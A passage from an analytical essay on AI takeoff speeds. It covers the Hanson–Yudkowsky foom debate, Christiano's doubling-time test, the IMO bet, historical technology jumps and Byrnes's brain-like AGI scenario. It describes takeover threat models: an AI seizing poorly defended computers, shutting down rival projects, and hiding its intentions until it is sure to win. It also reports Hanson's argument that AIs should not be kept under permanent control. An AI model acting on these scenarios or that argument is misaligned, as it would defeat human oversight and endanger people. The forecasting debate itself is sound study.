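Hanson made one exception, for brain emulation, which he thought might let a single group gain a lot very suddenly. An emulation that almost works is of little use, since an error in modelling the cells may leave it unable to think properly. "Total Tech Wars" describes two scenarios. If scanning and cell modelling are good enough well before computers are cheap enough, emulations will replace human workers gradually as computing costs fall. If the last modelling breakthrough comes when computers are already far cheaper than wages, the group that makes it could gain enormous wealth, and might turn this into military power if it believed itself to be in a total war. Hanson repeated the exception in 2014. Such a group would be moving existing mental skills from people to machines, so it would not have to invent thousands of them.

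This is a large exception, because in 2008 Hanson expected emulation to arrive before any other kind of human-level AI. His argument was really about ordinary software, which becomes useful long before it is complete, so its developers can sell it and competitors can imitate it. Language models have followed that pattern so far, with companies selling them while the models still made elementary mistakes.

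### Hanson's position after 2014

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and money spent now could not be spent then. Hanson (2022) began *Foom update* with the similar thought that people have usually waited for concrete examples before working out how to control something. In the year 1000, for example, nobody could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. The advice to wait depends on his doubts about foom, because waiting for examples is a bad plan if the first one may take over within weeks. There are now plenty of powerful AI systems to study, so by his own reasoning the case for waiting has weakened.

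Hanson restated his objection to foom in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He thought most fears about AI made sense in economic terms, as fears of losing familiar contests for money and power. But when he polled his 77,000 Twitter followers, most respondents mainly feared foom. He replied that very lumpy advances are rare, as are techniques that improve many abilities at once and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long. An advance with all of these features would be rarer still. This condenses his 2008 argument, but the features may not be independent, because a company has most reason to hide an advance when it is large and widely useful.

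He also relied more on the owners of AI systems, thinking it unlikely that companies would closely test and monitor very profitable AIs and still fail to notice radical changes in them. Commenters on LessWrong argued about this under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post by a writer who sided with Yudkowsky. One defended Hanson, saying that critics could not use an AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners missed its early growth, since it would become superintelligent only after it had foomed. Another answered that owners could miss the growth of an AI that wasn't superintelligent, because developers often don't know what a model can do before or during training, or even for some time afterwards. That is a fair objection to relying on owners, but a company that misjudges its own model does not necessarily pull ahead of its competitors.

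Hanson's forecast of growth changed more than his view of foom. In December 2008 he wrote that some time in the next century, growth would become a hundred to a thousand times faster, in a transition lasting several years. In the later summary quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the transition would come within "the next few centuries" and last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. That growth rate is at the slower end of his 2008 range.

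In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast with the writer Richard Hanania, Hanson said he didn't think people should worry very much about the principal–agent problem with AI, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests. By 2026 he was arguing that people should not even try to keep AIs under permanent control. In *Beware Othering AIs*, posted on 25 September, he compared the fear that free AIs would kill everyone to the slaveholders' claim that freed slaves would do so. He wrote that humans are special because of their culture, and that people are passing that culture on to AIs as they do to children. In his view, AIs may need discipline while immature but could eventually be free.

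Hanson's advice in the post still depends on his old argument, although the post did not mention foom and most of what Hanson (2026) published in *Overcoming Bias* that month was about culture and morality. Parents can correct a child over many years, among other adults and under laws that the child cannot simply overthrow. One of Hanson's readers objected that children do not become unimaginably smarter than their parents.

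## Yudkowsky's case for a local fast takeoff

Hanson based his forecasts on the growth of populations and economies. Yudkowsky thought those figures obscured the most important questions, which were what kinds of process had produced better designs on Earth and whether those processes had themselves improved.

### Optimisation and the protected level

Yudkowsky used the term *optimisation process* for anything that can find very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. If someone reassembled a car's atoms at random, the result would almost certainly not move. An engineer can deliberately arrange them into a working car. Natural selection has no purpose, but it produced equally unlikely animals because the variants that reproduced best became more common.

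He then distinguished the object level, which is the thing being improved, from the meta level, which is the process that improves it. Before humans, the object level included cats, whose anatomy is very complex. The meta level was natural selection, which consists of little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction. Natural selection did not work any better after producing a better cat. It did improve with the arrival of cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, but such changes were so rare that biologists organise the history of life around them.

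Human brains later became a second optimisation process. A beaver can build a dam but not a beehive, whereas people can design almost anything and pass on what they learn. Yet people still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Writing and science improved their thinking, but Yudkowsky considered this effect shallow compared with that of the brain itself. On his account, nearly all past progress came from a meta level that stayed almost fixed, first natural selection and then the brain.

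Yudkowsky argued that no fixed mind would set the pace of progress for an AI that could rewrite its own design. He compared this to reinvesting a bond's returns instead of keeping the investment constant, and concluded that one could not simply extend past growth curves to such an AI. But a weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own code, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from permission to redesign its brain.

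Some readers objected that this kind of feedback already existed. Early humans may have chosen clever mates, so that their intelligence helped shape later brains, and engineers were using computers to design better ones. Yudkowsky's argument still holds if a mind that can change all of its own workings improves much faster than one that can change only its tools. That is plausible, but nobody had observed such a mind, so he had to guess how much faster it would improve.

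### How progress could suddenly speed up

Yudkowsky relied on more than self-improvement. He described five sources of sudden change in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* and *Recursion, Magic*, posted on 24 and 25 November 2008. *Hard Takeoff*, posted on 2 December, added sudden gains in hardware. Its title is another name for foom.

In a *cascade*, one advance makes a different one possible. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then records of debts, and then writing. It also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. History can seem to jump during a cascade even if people are trying no harder than before. Yudkowsky thought a cascade had also carried human ancestors past other primates, but he admitted that this was a sample of one and that cascades are very hard to predict.

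A *cycle* is a repeated step whose output becomes its next input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team tested in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Fermi had calculated that *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission set off, would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th layer in place and the last control rod far enough out, *k* was 1.0006. At that value the neutron count doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have levelled off. The count had grown about 16,000-fold when Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

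Fermi's pile shows that a tiny change in a smooth process can produce a completely different result. But Fermi could calculate the threshold from a precise theory. A reader pointed out in the comments on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that Yudkowsky had no comparable model of AI. His example therefore made a threshold more believable but did not show that AI had one.

Yudkowsky used *insight* to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. As a contrast, he imagined a species that evolves the ability to add 5 to a number, and later to add 6 to odd numbers, but never discovers addition. Insights can lead to other insights, though nobody can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus twice as powerful. Yudkowsky expected programmers with an insight into intelligence to move suddenly ahead of those without it. He expected another jump once an AI understood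 the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

Yudkowsky used EURISKO, a program that Lenat wrote before he began Cyc, as an example of *recursion*, in which a system improves its own means of improvement. EURISKO worked by rules of thumb, some of which suggested new rules or changed old ones, including the rules for changing rules. For instance, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to a rule for investigating cases close to the extremes. It helped design computer chips and became champion at a space-war game without having played a human before. But its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped weed out its bad rules.

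Yudkowsky concluded that EURISKO lacked insight, so access to its own rules helped it little. Lenat had a different explanation, which led him to Cyc. The two explanations match the later dispute over architecture and content. Under either one, EURISKO is evidence that a program can change how it improves itself and still stop improving.

To illustrate *sudden access to hardware*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind. It would then take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent many legally. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also run on far more hardware, which would make it more likely to lead to others. For comparison, he wrote that human ancestors' brains had taken about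 five million years to grow fivefold.

Yudkowsky believed that existing computers had a great deal of unused capacity. Brain cells fire at most about a hundred times a second, far more slowly than a processor runs, but nobody knew how to turn a processor's speed into thought. The first good method might therefore produce a very fast mind on existing machines. This was a reasonable worry about a small project with a clever program. The leading developers of the 2020s already use some of the largest computer clusters in the world, so they have much less room for a sudden 10,000-fold gain.

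Yudkowsky called the fifth source in his original list *magic*, meaning methods that people cannot yet imagine, as Victorians could not have imagined nanotechnology. He later recognised that if no evidence could defeat this argument, nobody could learn anything about the world from it. He maintained that the rest of his case did not depend on it.

### Why he doubted a moderate pace

Yudkowsky argued that a process of this kind would probably either fizzle out or explode. If each round of improvement sets off another round 0.9 times as large, the total gain levels off at ten times the first improvement. If each round is instead 1.1 times as large, the fiftieth alone is more than a hundred times the size of the first. Progress would stay gentle only if further improvements became harder to find at almost exactly the rate at which the AI became better at finding them. He called this narrow range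 the "soft takeoff keyhole". He thought it even less likely that progress would stay smooth through every new insight and every move to larger hardware.

In the comments under *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compared the range of possible speeds of AI self-improvement to the range of temperatures in the universe. Most places are far too hot or too cold for people, who think of liveable temperatures as normal because they have experienced little else. He likewise expected most self-improving AIs to be either so slow that they seemed stuck or so fast that nobody could react.

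Phil Goetz, a commenter, asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff while saying that nobody could predict a takeoff's course mathematically. Yudkowsky answered that estimating the size of a small gap is easier than calculating the exact path of an object that may pass through it. This answer is valid if an AI's speed could fall almost anywhere over a huge range. Goetz replied that the speed could not vary that much, because humans would do the work on the AI for years and the AI would then depend for a time on a human economy to build its parts.

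Goetz's reply weakens the argument considerably. A process that starts at the pace of human researchers must pass through human timescales as it speeds up, so a period of moderate speed would not require a coincidence. Yudkowsky could still be right that such a period would be short. Another commenter noted that in the simplest equation for reinvested growth, the rate can take any value, and no natural line separates slow from fast.

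### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the dispute into a question that economists could study. If an AI uses its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and can then think more or better, how much further improvement does that thinking produce? He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and described three possibilities, using *k* in a loose comparison with Fermi's pile.

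If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, useful discoveries become so hard to find that improvement grows only with the logarithm of the mental work done. A million units of work would yield about 14 units of improvement, and adding those 14 to the original million would barely change the next result. Developers might build machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that they were not worth the cost.

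A *k* slightly above 1 gives an "intelligence combustion". AIs gradually do more of the world's mental work, and since no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress, the economy speeds up as a whole. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

Yudkowsky's own view was the third, an "intelligence explosion", which requires *k* to be well above 1 and each round to be short. The reaction in Fermi's pile grew slowly because it could not sustain itself without the 0.6% of neutrons that came out after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 counting only the immediate neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. By the same reasoning, an AI that needs a new chip factory for each gain will improve slowly even if its returns are good, while one that can rewrite its software or rent more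 computers could improve much faster. Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was that human ancestors had not needed exponentially more evolution for each further gain in intelligence. He called his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified".

His best guess was also that an AI would have to be far more capable than an optimising compiler to start such an explosion, but could be much less capable than many fast copies of von Neumann working on computer science. It might be good at designing AI but still poor at other tasks, such as persuading people. Since earlier advances had not set off an explosion, he gave the next advance much less than a 50% chance of doing so, though he thought it much more likely that some advance would in the coming decades.

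Yudkowsky asked each side to write down how it thought investment in thinking turned into results, state which historical facts would rule out which curves, and spell out its remaining assumptions. He did not measure the returns himself. In *New report*, where he announced the paper, he said he hoped economists would take up the problem. His request to both sides was an advance on the debate, since two people who disagree about a curve can at least look for data. It also shows that he could demonstrate little in 2008.

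### Why one project might pull ahead

In 2013 Yudkowsky compared AI projects with countries to consider whether one project would get most of the benefit. China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, partly because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Human ancestors, by contrast, kept moving ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not acquire their genetic improvements. He therefore expected a local takeoff if an AI's gains stayed inside the system that made them.

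He set out two extreme cases, which differ in several ways at once:

| Condition | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to share improvements cheaply | Similar enough to trade knowledge and code |
| Leading projects | Few | Many |
| New discoveries | Projects keep most of them secret | Projects publish or sell nearly all of them |
| Main source of an AI's progress | Its own changes to itself | The wider AI economy and academic research |
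| Effect of adding hardware | One system grows and keeps its goals | Large systems split into parts with separate goals |
| Gap between projects | A small lead suddenly becomes huge | Followers catch up and leads stay small |

In a local fast takeoff, a lead of seven days might be enough for the first AI to shut down its competitors. If two projects double their capability every day, the one that is a week ahead is 128 times as capable as the other, but if they double it every year, a week's lead makes the leader only a little over 1% more capable.

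Yudkowsky thought that high enough returns would produce a single winner whatever the other conditions. He gave the deliberately absurd example of a trick that leads to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery. A competitor would be unlikely to find the trick within those five seconds, and the first AI would have no reason to sell it. He also expected one large mind to think better than many small ones exchanging words, though he had no direct evidence about minds larger than a human's.

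These were the main reasons he leaned towards a local takeoff. He put less weight on the variety of AI designs than he had in 2008, because Hanson had given a reason to expect more standardisation. Open-source chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared algorithms, which also moved him towards thinking that a global takeoff was possible. He added that the outcome might depend on policy if local and global takeoffs were about equally likely.

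Hanson's complaint about untested theories also applied to Yudkowsky's account of optimisation, and he objected that, even if true, it explained little about inequality between projects. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument addresses inequality, but only by assuming that returns are very high and each round is very short. Nobody had measured either for AI, so the complaint about untested theories still applied to the most important step.

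### What Yudkowsky later revised

More than a decade after the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had presented to Hanson. In 2008 he had expected the biggest change to come when an AI could understand and rewrite its own design. He now accepted that developers might first get large gains by using more hardware or training for longer.

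Yudkowsky came to separate two claims. He was confident that an AI somewhat above von Neumann's level, with access to its own code, could improve itself to superintelligence. He was much less sure how fast progress would be before that point, or whether larger training runs would take an AI past it. This is a significant change because self-improvement no longer has to drive early progress. It also leaves more room for the gradual progress Hanson expected, at least until AI reaches roughly human ability.

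Yudkowsky also distinguished the speed of an AI's growth from the speed of its attack. An AI that wanted to take over would hide its intentions and wait until it was almost certain to win, so people might notice nothing until the last few seconds. A takeover could then look sudden even if the AI had become powerful slowly.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that if anyone built superintelligence with anything like current methods, it would kill everyone, a conclusion that does not depend on foom.

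Yudkowsky has claimed that events since 2008 favoured him over Hanson, and he thought AlphaGo and its successors were surprising on Hanson's view. Christiano pressed him to test his broader outlook by betting on near-term trends in AI, such as spending and profits. Yudkowsky was slow to name a bet and described his own story as roughly business as usual until the world starts to end sharply. He wrote that both he and Christiano would forecast the near future by extending straight lines wherever they could. If so, years of steady progress would do little to show which of them was right about what happens afterwards.

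## The later view that progress is continuous but still fast

Yudkowsky and Christiano might both forecast the next few years by extrapolating current trends, but they disagreed about how those trends would end. Christiano had set out his view in a February 2018 blog post, "Takeoff Speeds". Like Hanson, he expected AI to transform the economy gradually, but he did not rely on brain emulation or expect the change to be a century away. He argued that progress would be continuous, meaning without large jumps above the earlier trend, and thought it could still remake the world within a few years.

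### A test based on doubling times

Christiano turned "slow takeoff" into a testable prediction. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and to double over an eight-year period before it first doubled within two years.

| Doubling time | Annual growth | Output after four years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% | 1.12 |
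| 8 years | 9.1% | 1.41 |
| 4 years | 19% | 2 |
| 2 years | 41% | 4 |
| 1 year | 100% | 16 |

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes a doubling in four years, or growth of about 19% a year, while the fastest doubling so far took about 15 years. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, output would rise sixteenfold in 15 years. In a fast takeoff, growth might instead go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period near 30%.

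Failing the test would be very unusual. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for cases where output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One case from the later Middle Ages came close, but output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth may have been recovery.

Yudkowsky went through the post line by line on 14 September 2021, in a chat whose log Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later published. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come first, but he rejected Christiano's description of the alternative. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no period of 3,000% growth that anyone would live through.

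This makes the test hard to use as a bet. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a related forecast of a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. He admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. A four-year doubling would be strong evidence for Christiano, but ordinary growth until then would not favor either man, because both predict it.

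### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano's main argument is that the world would change dramatically before the most powerful AI systems arrived. For most things people want to make, a slightly worse version is easier to make than the finished one, so if many people are trying, someone will probably make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would itself be very powerful, and would produce almost as much growth and military strength.

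He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that before an AI can speed up AI research radically, an earlier one will speed it up considerably, and one before that slightly. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean five days instead of five years, and again pointed to the sharp threshold in Fermi's nuclear pile.

Astral Codex Ten found this reply unconvincing. Human researchers were already using Codex, an AI tool that writes code, so AI was contributing a little to AI research. As the tools improve, each breakthrough should need fewer hours of human work, until it needs almost none. Removing the last few minutes of human work would then make little difference. A sudden takeoff would require a long stretch in which better tools hardly helped, followed by a system that could do everything. That is possible, but the claim that progress will follow this specific pattern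 needs its own evidence.

Yudkowsky's better objection was to the second step. He accepted that a less capable system always comes first but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. A system might contain 19 of the 20 necessary insights and still be useless for the task that mattered. He asked where to find a company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing might do nothing suspicious, whereas one that could hide everything might attack.

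He also thought regulation would keep weaker systems from changing the economy. An AI that can drive cars still needs permission to put them on the road, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when approval takes months. This objection is reasonable for world output, but it applies less to uses that need no permit, such as writing software.

These examples reflected a disagreement about what should be continuous. Astral Codex Ten imagined an AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 earns a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, transforms society. Yudkowsky said people could always find such a smooth line afterwards, but nobody knew in advance where on it the dangerous abilities would appear. Christiano answered that he would forecast gradual change in any measure Yudkowsky cared about and would name,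 including the jobs AI does and the money people pay for it.

Christiano is right that a theory of sudden change should identify something that changes suddenly. But a smooth trend gives useful warning only if people know roughly what AI can do at each level. Developers can predict how much a model's error will fall and still not know which new skills it will gain.

### How often technologies have jumped

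AI Impacts, which had interviewed Hanson, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reported on 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure. For each possible jump, the researchers calculated how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach the new level. If a record had been rising by one metre a year and then suddenly rose by 150 metres, the jump would count as about 150 years of progress.

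Grace found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and another five worth between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts listed these ten:

| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of sending a message across the Atlantic |
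| Second lasting attempt at a cable, 1866 | The same |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1958 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic |
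| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction |

The researchers found ten jumps in 37 trends, but they had looked for technologies that people already suspected of having jumped. AI Impacts warned that this probably skewed the sample heavily towards large jumps. Grace thought closer checking might change one or two entries, but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. *A prior for technological discontinuities* made a rough estimate from 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big jump. If closer study confirmed a third of those, the rate would be four in 50, and the paper suggests even that might be too high.

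Large jumps therefore do happen, but they are uncommon, and most of those on the list had little effect on the wider economy. The *Great Eastern* was a much bigger ship than any before it. The first Atlantic cable failed within weeks. Nuclear weapons are the important exception, because they changed the balance of military power almost at once.

The study is also weaker evidence about something entirely new. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats the start of progress on a measure separately from a jump in progress already under way. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most mental work that people can.) If general intelligence is something machines either have or lack, the history of ships and bridges is a poor guide to its arrival. The main evidence for that possibility is the human lead over chimpanzees, which Christiano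 thought was weak evidence because evolution had not been selecting for skill with technology.

### Secret ingredients and efficient markets

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky expected the first transformative AI to depend on a discovery about how to make machines think, rather than on a larger version of an existing model such as GPT-3. He compared it to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The brothers had built earlier prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. He also cited Bitcoin, since no cryptocurrency a year earlier had used most of the same ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions.

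Christiano thought such secrets were rare in any field where many people were looking for them. It usually takes a lot of work to make something valuable, and in a large industry someone has normally tried the easy improvements already. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano could accept a secret in a tiny industry if the invention was worth almost nothing at first. Both examples fit this fairly well, because the inventions were sudden but changed the world gradually. The Wrights' first aeroplane stayed in the air for less than a minute, and Bitcoin took years to become a big business.

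The atomic bomb fits less well. A nuclear reaction releases millions of times more energy per kilogram than a chemical one, and the first bombs could destroy a city. But they came from an enormous wartime programme, so they are better evidence that a large secret project can produce a sudden military advantage than that a small team with a clever idea can.

Christiano's argument depends on investment. He would not be surprised if people spent $1 billion a year on a technology whose profits jumped from nothing to $1 billion a year. But he found it crazy to imagine someone spending $1 billion and then earning $100 billion a year, because investors who saw that opportunity coming would have spent far more, far earlier. He explained AlphaGo's jump similarly. Too few people had cared about Go programs to make the smaller improvements that would have preceded it, and he expected fewer such surprises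 once AI attracted hundreds of billions of dollars.

This argument is stronger than a general assumption that progress is smooth, because it explains when jumps should happen. A clear weakness is that investors can fund only the opportunities they recognise. Even in a rich industry, they could miss a method that looks worthless until it is nearly complete.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one forecast they disagreed on: whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano recorded the terms in February 2022, when he gave a gold medal an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. His first guesses had been lower, but he raised them after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

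They measured the stakes in credibility. If an AI won the gold medal, Yudkowsky would have given that outcome twice the probability Christiano did, a difference of one bit. If not, Christiano would have given the correct outcome a probability of 0.92 to Yudkowsky's 0.84, a difference of about an eighth of a bit.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced in July 2025 that a Google DeepMind system had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the contest's time limits. It scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Olympiad officials graded the proofs but did not examine the system. OpenAI reported the same score for its own system, using its own graders. Neither system solved the sixth problem, the hardest that year.

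On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had earlier posted his conditions for conceding. He also wrote there that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. The result appears to meet his conditions, although his doubts about the hardest problem proved correct.

Christiano had said that an IMO gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on steadily larger models. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), he planned to raise it less if the hardest problems remained unsolved. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the result revealed little because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI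 systems could already do, and the sixth was far beyond them.

The bet was a better test of when AI would reach a certain level than of whether it would get there suddenly. Google DeepMind had scored 28 points in 2024, so the gain in 2025 was a single problem. The improvement in speed and independence looks much larger. The 2024 systems needed experts to translate the questions into a formal language and took two to three days of computation, while the 2025 system read the ordinary text and finished within the 4.5 hours allowed for each day's problems.

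### Where Christiano and Hanson differ

Astral Codex Ten presents Christiano as Hanson's successor and says Hanson expected change over decades or centuries. That is true of Hanson's timelines but not of the takeoff he forecast in 2008, which could have come close to failing Christiano's test. Hanson thought the economy might be doubling every year within three years of its first clear departure from trend. If growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling were 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, output would grow by a factor of about 2.2, passing the test's threshold of 2, but with growth of 5%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the factor would be only 1.8.

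Hanson and Christiano differed more on timing and on the kind of AI they expected. Hanson's estimate was a century or more, while Christiano in 2022 gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. Christiano also didn't need an exception like the one Hanson made for brain emulation, because he was thinking of machine learning, where systems that almost work have customers.

Christiano was a gradualist, but he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. He appears to have raised this to between 40% and 50% in a later comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Almost all of that probability was now on cases close to the boundary of his test, and he gave the more abrupt takeoff that Yudkowsky's side had in mind less than a 10% chance.

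Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, also expected progress to be continuous but fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. The essay compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

### Small leads on a steep curve

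Christiano's test measures world output, so it cannot settle the dispute over whether a takeoff would be local. World output could double in four years whether thousands of companies shared the growth or one company produced most of it.

Smooth growth can also turn a small lead into a large advantage, as in Yudkowsky's example of a seven-day lead. A six-month lead would make a developer about 9% more capable than its nearest rival if capability doubled every four years, and 41% more capable if it doubled every year, which are the rates in Christiano's test. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be 64 times as capable as its rival, even though neither had jumped above its own trend.

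Whether a factor of 64 would let the leader take control depends on what it can do with the advantage before the rival catches up. It might break into the rival's computers or disable its weapons, but it might also need factories that take years to build. Faster AI could also shorten the six-month lead by helping the rival copy the leader's methods, or lengthen it if the leader kept its best systems for its own research. Hanson's arguments about leaks and trade therefore still matter in Christiano's scenario, but leaks and trade would have to spread advances faster as progress speeds up.

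A gradual takeoff gives governments and competitors more warning. They might see the first years of unusual growth, test AI systems slightly less capable than people, and stop a leader before its advantage becomes decisive. Yudkowsky doubted that they would use the time well. He pointed to the Covid pandemic, when officials let drug regulators keep to their usual pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once their own supplies were secure.

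### Byrnes's case for a sudden breakthrough

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defended a scenario much closer to Yudkowsky's original one, the "brain in a box in a basement". Byrnes, a physicist by training, studies how the human brain works in order to make AI safe. He thinks large language models will level off before they become fully general, and that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the brain does, will go further.

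Byrnes argues that the brain shows that a fairly simple method of learning can produce abilities as varied as farming and rocket science, though researchers have not yet found that method. In his view, language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, a shortcut that a system working things out for itself would lack. Such a system might look unimpressive until its designers had nearly everything right. A little more research might then turn an obscure program into one far beyond human ability. He also expects the new method to need surprisingly little computing power, which would let a small team run it.

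This avoids some of the evidence against the 2008 version of foom, because years of steady progress in language models would be weak evidence about a different method that nobody had finished. Christiano's investors could also miss such a method, because its developers would have little to sell before it was finished.

The obvious reply in Christiano's style is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes that when a technology could be extremely profitable, people rarely make a sudden breakthrough that they could have made years earlier. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo bat", a baseball bat with a new shape that became popular in 2025. They show that people can overlook a simple improvement for a long time, but both are far less valuable than general AI and have attracted less research.

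His claim that language models will level off is also open to doubt. He repeated it in August 2025, a few weeks after the Olympiad results, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025). Those results do not refute him, since solving contest problems is far from doing everything a person can. But language models have kept improving, and each gain makes it harder for an obscure new method to overtake them.

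Language models might also find the new method. If they were already doing much of AI research, the breakthrough would come from an industry that was speeding up, and the developers with the best models would be the most likely to make it. Those developers could also test it immediately on far more computers than a basement team could afford. Byrnes's scenario is most plausible if the discovery comes before language models do much of the research, or if it depends on an idea that large companies have no reason to pursue.

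## Why humans outgrew chimpanzees: brain design or accumulated culture

Byrnes's scenario assumes that the human brain contains a fairly simple and very powerful method of learning. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the same idea by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two lineages separated about six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, yet only humans took over the world. If a small change in brain design explains this, a small change in an AI's design might have an equally large effect.

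The other explanation is culture, the knowledge and skills that people learn from one another. On this view, the change in the brain only allowed people to start accumulating culture, which made them powerful much later. A new AI would then have to start without that knowledge or draw on the same knowledge as everyone else.

### What each man took from the case

In "Surprised by Brains", a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a believer and a skeptic arguing about the first human ancestors. The skeptic says that chimpanzees share 95% of these ancestors' genes, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything it offered in return would be worth. He can't say why such a small genetic difference matters so much, but his guesses include that learning might compound during childhood, or that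 thinking might have a threshold at which "a single missing gear spells the difference between walking and flying".

Yudkowsky returned to the subject at Jane Street in 2011, arguing that evolution had not had time to build complex new machinery since humans and chimpanzees split. He said people have nearly the same brain areas as chimpanzees, though some are larger in people. Chimpanzees know how to fish for ants with a branch, but such knowledge does not make them better than people at any science. He concluded that "anyone who doesn't have the architecture isn't really in the running".

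Hanson agreed that something had changed in the brain, and thought it was probably the ability to pass on culture through language. But he thought most human power came later, because "we used this ability to collect cultural content and built up a vast society". If a group of people with improved brains were left alone in a forest, he argued, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had so much more knowledge. He thought an AI in a basement would need many more changes as important as the one that gave humans culture to take over the world, while Yudkowsky thought one or two would be enough.

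Hanson also suggested that chimpanzees could do many jobs if they were willing to take orders. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Kanzi, a bonobo (a close relative of the chimpanzee) who picked up human symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi learned a remarkable amount but never became a scientist, which shows that access to human culture does little without a brain that can use it. Hanson had already granted that the brain mattered, so the example doesn't settle how many comparable improvements in design remain for an AI to find.

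### Tests on toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the two explanations against each other. If people simply have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes at every kind of task. If people instead have a special talent for learning from others, children should be ahead mainly on social tasks until schooling and culture improve their other skills. The researchers gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks involved communicating, copying and understanding what someone intends.

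| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
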